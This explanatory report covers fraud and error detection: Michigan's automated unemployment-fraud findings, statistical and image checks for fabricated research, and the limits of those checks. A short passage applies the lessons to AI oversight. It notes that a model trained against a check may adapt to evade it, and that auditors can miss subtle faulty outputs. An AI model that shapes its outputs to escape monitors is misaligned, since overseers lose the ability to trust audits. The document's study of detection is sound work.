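The agency could have discovered the problem by checking a small random sample. At an error rate of 93%, a careful review of 50 computer-only accusations would have found about 46 wrong. Appeals also suggested a high error rate. Open Minds reports that a state audit in February 2016 found that the fraud finding had been upheld in only 8% of them. People who appeal are more likely to be innocent than those who don't, so the overall error rate could not be calculated from that figure alone, but it was bad enough to justify a random audit.

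Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes its later agreement to make its new practices binding. The state also refunded more than $20 million and now requires human oversight before it charges anyone with fraud. The effect of this oversight depends on whether staff can get evidence the computer lacks and have time to use it.

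### What carries over to AI oversight

Fraud investigators and people who oversee AI systems both look for rare events, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Both also have far more items than their reviewers can check. Random audits, limits on each reviewer's workload and decisions based on cost therefore apply to AI outputs in much the same way.

Both groups also face behavior that changes in response to detection. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes this about fraud and recommends systems that make it harder to invent frauds that escape notice. An AI model may adapt faster than a criminal when its developer uses the check in training, so a single training run may make last month's audit evidence out of date.

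The comparison between fraud and AI errors is weakest on how each is discovered. The owner of a stolen card can dispute a charge, and card issuers set a deadline for disputes. Once it has passed, a bank has some reason to treat an undisputed payment as genuine. A user who believes a chatbot's wrong answer has no reason to complain, so the lack of a complaint isn't evidence that the answer was right, however much time has passed. Some AI errors become obvious, as when a program crashes, but a subtle mistake in a safety analysis may not cause a visible loss until much later, if ever.

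This also makes random audits less reliable for AI. A fraud investigator can call the cardholder, but an auditor reading a technical argument may have nobody to call and may miss the same error as the original rater. If auditors recognize only half of the bad outputs and find five in a sample of 1,000, the sample probably contained about ten. A developer can estimate the share that auditors recognize by adding outputs with known errors to the sample, but only for the kinds of errors people already know how to plant.

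## Field records from the detection of fabricated research

Peer reviewers are experts who judge manuscripts for scientific journals before publication. Like people who rate AI outputs, they read a technical document written to convince them and usually can't see the work behind it. They have approved papers that report averages no set of answers could produce, and papers that use one photograph to represent two different experiments. Arithmetic or image comparison later exposed these errors. The records are therefore a close test of what automated checks add to expert judgment.

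### Averages that cannot be right

The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is mathematically possible. Suppose 28 people answer a question with whole numbers, and a paper gives their mean answer as 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 after rounding, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the paper contains a mistake. Few reviewers would notice it, because 5.19 looks as plausible as 5.18.

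If fewer than 100 people answer, only some two-decimal means are possible. For *n* people, an invented mean with random decimals fails the test with probability

1 − n/100,

which is 72% for 28 people and 10% for 90. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test can't catch anything. The same happens if each of the 28 people answers four questions and the paper averages all 112 answers.

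A failed test does not reveal the cause. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the other 27 could have given answers totaling 140, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. The mean would then be correct and only the number of people would be wrong.

The psychologists who devised the test applied it to 71 articles from leading journals and found at least one impossible mean in 36. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received them for nine. All nine articles contained at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. The researchers who did not share their data may have had worse problems, or they may not have had time to find old files.

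People can also find contradictions by reading closely. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists searched 100 reports for contradictory statements without knowing which reports journals had retracted. The median number of contradictions per report was four in the retracted reports and zero in the others. However, about a quarter of the unretracted reports contained five or more, so contradictions alone are a poor basis for an accusation.

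### Examining the patient records

John Carlisle, an anesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), he counted copied data, impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, and called a trial a "zombie" if these problems fatally damaged it.

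| What Carlisle examined | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manuscript, without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| The manuscript and individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

The two groups differed partly because, until March 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for suspicious trials. The journal then began requesting them routinely from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, including China, South Korea, India and Egypt. Suspicion explains little of the gap, however, because Carlisle found false data in 8 of the 16 trials with spreadsheets from the first period (50%) and in about 59 of the 137 from the second (43%).

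Selecting trials by country could have biased the results more, but comparing trials within the seven countries largely removes that bias. Before the change, Carlisle found false data in 12 of 184 trials from these countries (7%), and afterwards in 50 of 126 (40%). Both figures include trials without spreadsheets, so they don't depend on which trials Carlisle chose to investigate. Unless researchers in these countries suddenly began submitting far more false data, most of the increase came from seeing the records. The 44% figure still may not apply to other countries or journals, and one person made all the judgments. *Anaesthesia* later stopped selecting trials by country. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that from June 2023 to February 2024 the journal requested patient data for every trial it sent to peer review.

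A spreadsheet makes false data easier to detect because it contains thousands of values, while a manuscript typically gives averages for about five characteristics of the patients. Carlisle used software to color repeated values, plot columns in order and calculate how often a sequence would recur by chance. These methods helped reveal patterns but did not automatically determine whether the data were false. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet and sometimes found false data only on a second or third look.

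Experts missed some false data despite many hours of attention. Carlisle had edited one paper through five revisions, and the journal published it before requesting the patient data. Copied blocks became obvious once Carlisle sorted the spreadsheet's 536 rows by age, height and weight. In another trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision. The researchers explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

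A manuscript alone is occasionally enough to reveal fabrication. One reported 32 patient counts, such as 26 out of 100, and all 32 were even. If odd and even counts were equally likely, this would happen about once in four billion trials.

### Trial groups that are too alike or too different

Carlisle had earlier developed a check that needs only the published averages. In a randomized trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, so the groups should differ in age or weight only as much as chance allows. For each such characteristic, the check calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the reported difference would be. It converts the p-values into standard scores *z* and combines them:

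Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k.

A combined score far from zero means that the groups are either suspiciously alike or suspiciously different, depending on its sign. Reviewers tend to find similar groups reassuring. According to *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, some researchers who fabricated trials tried to pass peer review by making the groups similar, but made them so similar that it exposed the fabrication.

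*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) applied the check to 5,087 published trials. Chance alone should put 10% of trials in the most extreme tenth of the range. The actual share was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among retracted ones. At a much stricter probability threshold of 1 in 10,000, the check flagged 8 of 72 retracted trials (11%) and 82 of 5,015 others (1.6%). Some of those 82 may also have been faulty, so 1.6% isn't a false-alarm rate. Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* reports that journals later retracted at least 10 of the 90 flagged trials and corrected six.

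The formula assumes that the characteristics are independent, which they rarely are. If one group happens to be heavier, it will probably also have higher blood pressure, and the check counts the same chance difference twice. Suppose seven characteristics each have a score of 1, a score that chance alone would equal or exceed 16% of the time. If they are independent, the combined score is 7/√7 ≈ 2.65, and the probability falls to 0.4%. If all seven measure the same thing, the true probability is still 16%. *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* raised this objection to an analysis of 33 trials whose lead researcher had admitted fraud, disputing the statistics but not the conclusion.

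Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, measured how much the check's results depend on assuming that baseline characteristics are uncorrelated. They applied the check to 568 trials from all areas of medicine and found 26.2% in the most extreme tenth, where chance predicts 10%. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of characteristics reduced this to 17.1%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduced it to 9.2%. They consider it unlikely that all characteristics are correlated as strongly as 0.8, but nobody knows the right value for each trial.

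Another common cause of extreme results is confusion between the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary, and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. A paper that labels the standard error as the standard deviation therefore makes an ordinary difference between two such groups look ten times as large relative to chance. Klang and Olsson calculate that mislabeling in either direction could explain about a fifth of the extreme results.

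The check can also fail when people use it on the wrong data. Some researchers have adapted it to yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a patient smokes, but *On the incorrect use of Carlisle’s method for dichotomous variables* (2022) shows that the resulting p-values are wrong by orders of magnitude. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* partly addressed some of the other problems by comparing suspicious trials with a large collection of real ones instead of a theoretical ideal.

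Even a perfectly calibrated version of this check would miss most false data. Of the 526 submissions to *Anaesthesia*, 25 had a combined probability below 1%, and these included only 12 of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data (16%). A journal that requested spreadsheets only for flagged submissions would not have seen the evidence against the other 61.

### Duplicated images

Biology papers often include photographs of cells, tissue or western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) found inappropriate duplications in 782 of 20,621 published papers, or 3.8%. Bik examined every paper by eye, and the other two then reviewed each suspected duplication. They counted only the papers on which all three agreed, which were 90.4% of those Bik selected. This made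 false alarms unlikely, but the miss rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the papers that Bik had passed.

*A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* directly compares checking by eye with software. The biologist Sholto David checked 715 papers by eye and then ran them through Imagetwin, a commercial program that looks for matching areas within a paper and in a library of published images. The two steps together found duplications in 115 papers. David had missed 41 of these, so his own detection rate was at most 64%. According to Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper*, the software found almost all of the papers that David had caught.

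Some of the differences are easy to explain. In *Lashing out at Toxicology Reports*, David (2023) describes small, hard-to-see cloned areas that the software found. But David also noticed enlarged cells pasted into a tissue image, with a brushed outline hiding the sharp edges. A search for duplicates could not find these because nothing in the image matched anything else. David also found pictures of nanoparticles taken from a chemical company's sales page. Imagetwin's library does not include papers behind a paywall, so it can miss images stolen from them.

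The comparison probably makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because David used it on his second look at the papers, and a second look without it might also have found more. Outside reviewers pointed out that one person made every decision and that the study gave no examples of the software's false alarms. *ImageTwin* (2023), a blog post by a former collaborator of the program's founder, reports many false alarms and poor results on western blots, and objects that nobody knew the true number of duplications.

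*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a 2025 study of research on brain hemorrhage, also combined visual inspection with Imagetwin. It favors using both methods, partly because the software's results can depend on how someone scans the files.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 15 journals, has used Imagetwin since 2023. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full year of use, when the society screened papers that editors had already accepted.

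| Result | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| Screened with Imagetwin | 2,627 |
| Image problem of any kind | 410 |
| Duplicated image | 248 |
| Referred to editors | 12 |
| Acceptance revoked | 6 |

When the software flagged a duplication, an image specialist looked at it and then subtracted one image from the other in Photoshop, which leaves solid black if the two are identical. Only duplications that passed all three steps went to the ethics staff, who contacted the researchers and sometimes asked for the original files. This protects researchers from the software's false alarms, but it doesn't catch duplications the software misses, because the specialist checks only what the software flags. The software also couldn't screen graphs or drawings.

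Chaturvedi and colleagues found duplication in 248 of the 2,627 manuscripts they screened, or 9.4%. They divided by 6,416 accepted manuscripts to get a rate of 3.9%, which they note is close to the 3.8% from a 2016 study. The 9.4% may be the fairer figure to compare, because that study selected papers likely to contain photographs.

### Finding out why

A check can prove that two supposedly different photographs are the same, but the paper alone can't show why. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, published in 2025, argues that nobody should suggest fraud from published data alone, because only an investigation can distinguish it from honest error. Readers mainly need to know whether a result is reliable, so a journal can correct or withdraw a paper before anyone settles the question of blame.

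Most of ASM's cases were innocent. Researchers had left a placeholder image in a figure, mislabeled a folder or reused a control image without saying so. If the society had treated every duplication as fraud, it would have accused the teams behind 248 manuscripts. It revoked six acceptances, but even these revocations don't prove fraud. Its reasons included missing original data, and an honest laboratory that lost its files may look the same as one that never had the data.

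The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated 11 trials that Carlisle's check had flagged out of 934. The journal's editor said the flag was wrong in five cases, according to CBS News' *Why a major study on the Mediterranean diet was retracted*. Springston's *Researchers Revisit Landmark Nutrition Trial* quotes a statement from the editors that, in five others, the researchers had confused standard deviations with standard errors. In the last, a trial of the Mediterranean diet with about 7,500 participants, one site had enrolled people from the same household without assigning each of them at random. The journal retracted the report and published a new analysis with the same main conclusion. Six of the 11 flags therefore pointed to real errors, but none to fraud.

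The editor said that contacting the researchers resolved ten of the cases within a week, so asking privately can limit the harm from a false alarm. Image problems took longer. ASM's cases needed 14 emails on average, and complex ones needed up to 42. Staff spent an average of 1.5 hours on a problem handled before publication, compared with up to 10 hours on one handled afterwards. The society now screens manuscripts at the revision stage, so that researchers no longer have an acceptance withdrawn.

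A mistaken public accusation could do far more damage, because the penalties for fraud are severe. Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing* reports that Harvard dismissed a behavioral scientist after independent investigators exposed data fraud, and that the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay $15 million to settle a lawsuit David had started. David was due to receive $2.63 million of it. Such rewards encourage people to look for fraud, but they give accusers a financial interest in the outcome. None of these records includes a count of the innocent researchers who came under suspicion.

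Expectations can also make accusations unfair. Carlisle trusted a trial less if its researchers had already submitted a fatally flawed one, and asked whether a similar process had magnified any personal bias against China and Egypt. An editor who requests patient data mainly from certain countries will find false data mainly there, just as banks find fraud mainly among the transactions they investigate.

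People can also dismiss a correct flag. When David pointed out that two tissue images overlapped, one of the researchers replied that the pathologist had probably cut a similar region from both groups of rats. An editor could test this explanation by comparing fine details, since two different animals would not have identical cells in the same positions. Investigations are harder when they need an institution's help. *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities to investigate suspicious trials, and researchers could submit rejected trials elsewhere. About a third of the trials with false data later appeared in a journal.

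### Fabrication with AI

AI can help check research as well as fabricate it. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reported that agents were finding errors in decades-old papers. An agent may flag a suspicious number without being told which test to apply, but someone still has to confirm the error.

Fabricated papers are also becoming harder to recognize. In The Scientist's *Detection or Deception*, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac says chatbots produce good text without the traces of plagiarism that investigators used to look for. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, Bik says AI can create convincing photographs and datasets. A newly generated photograph has no original for duplication software to match. Chaturvedi and colleagues consider the current tools for detecting AI-made images unreliable.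 There is little evidence so far on how many fabricated papers use AI.

Checks on numbers have a similar weakness. An invented mean may fail the GRIM test, but a mean that a program calculates from 28 invented answers will always pass. A program can also invent patients and assign them to groups at random, which would produce ordinary differences between the groups and no copied rows. A journal would then need evidence that is harder to simulate, such as laboratory instrument files or confirmation from the hospital that the patients exist.
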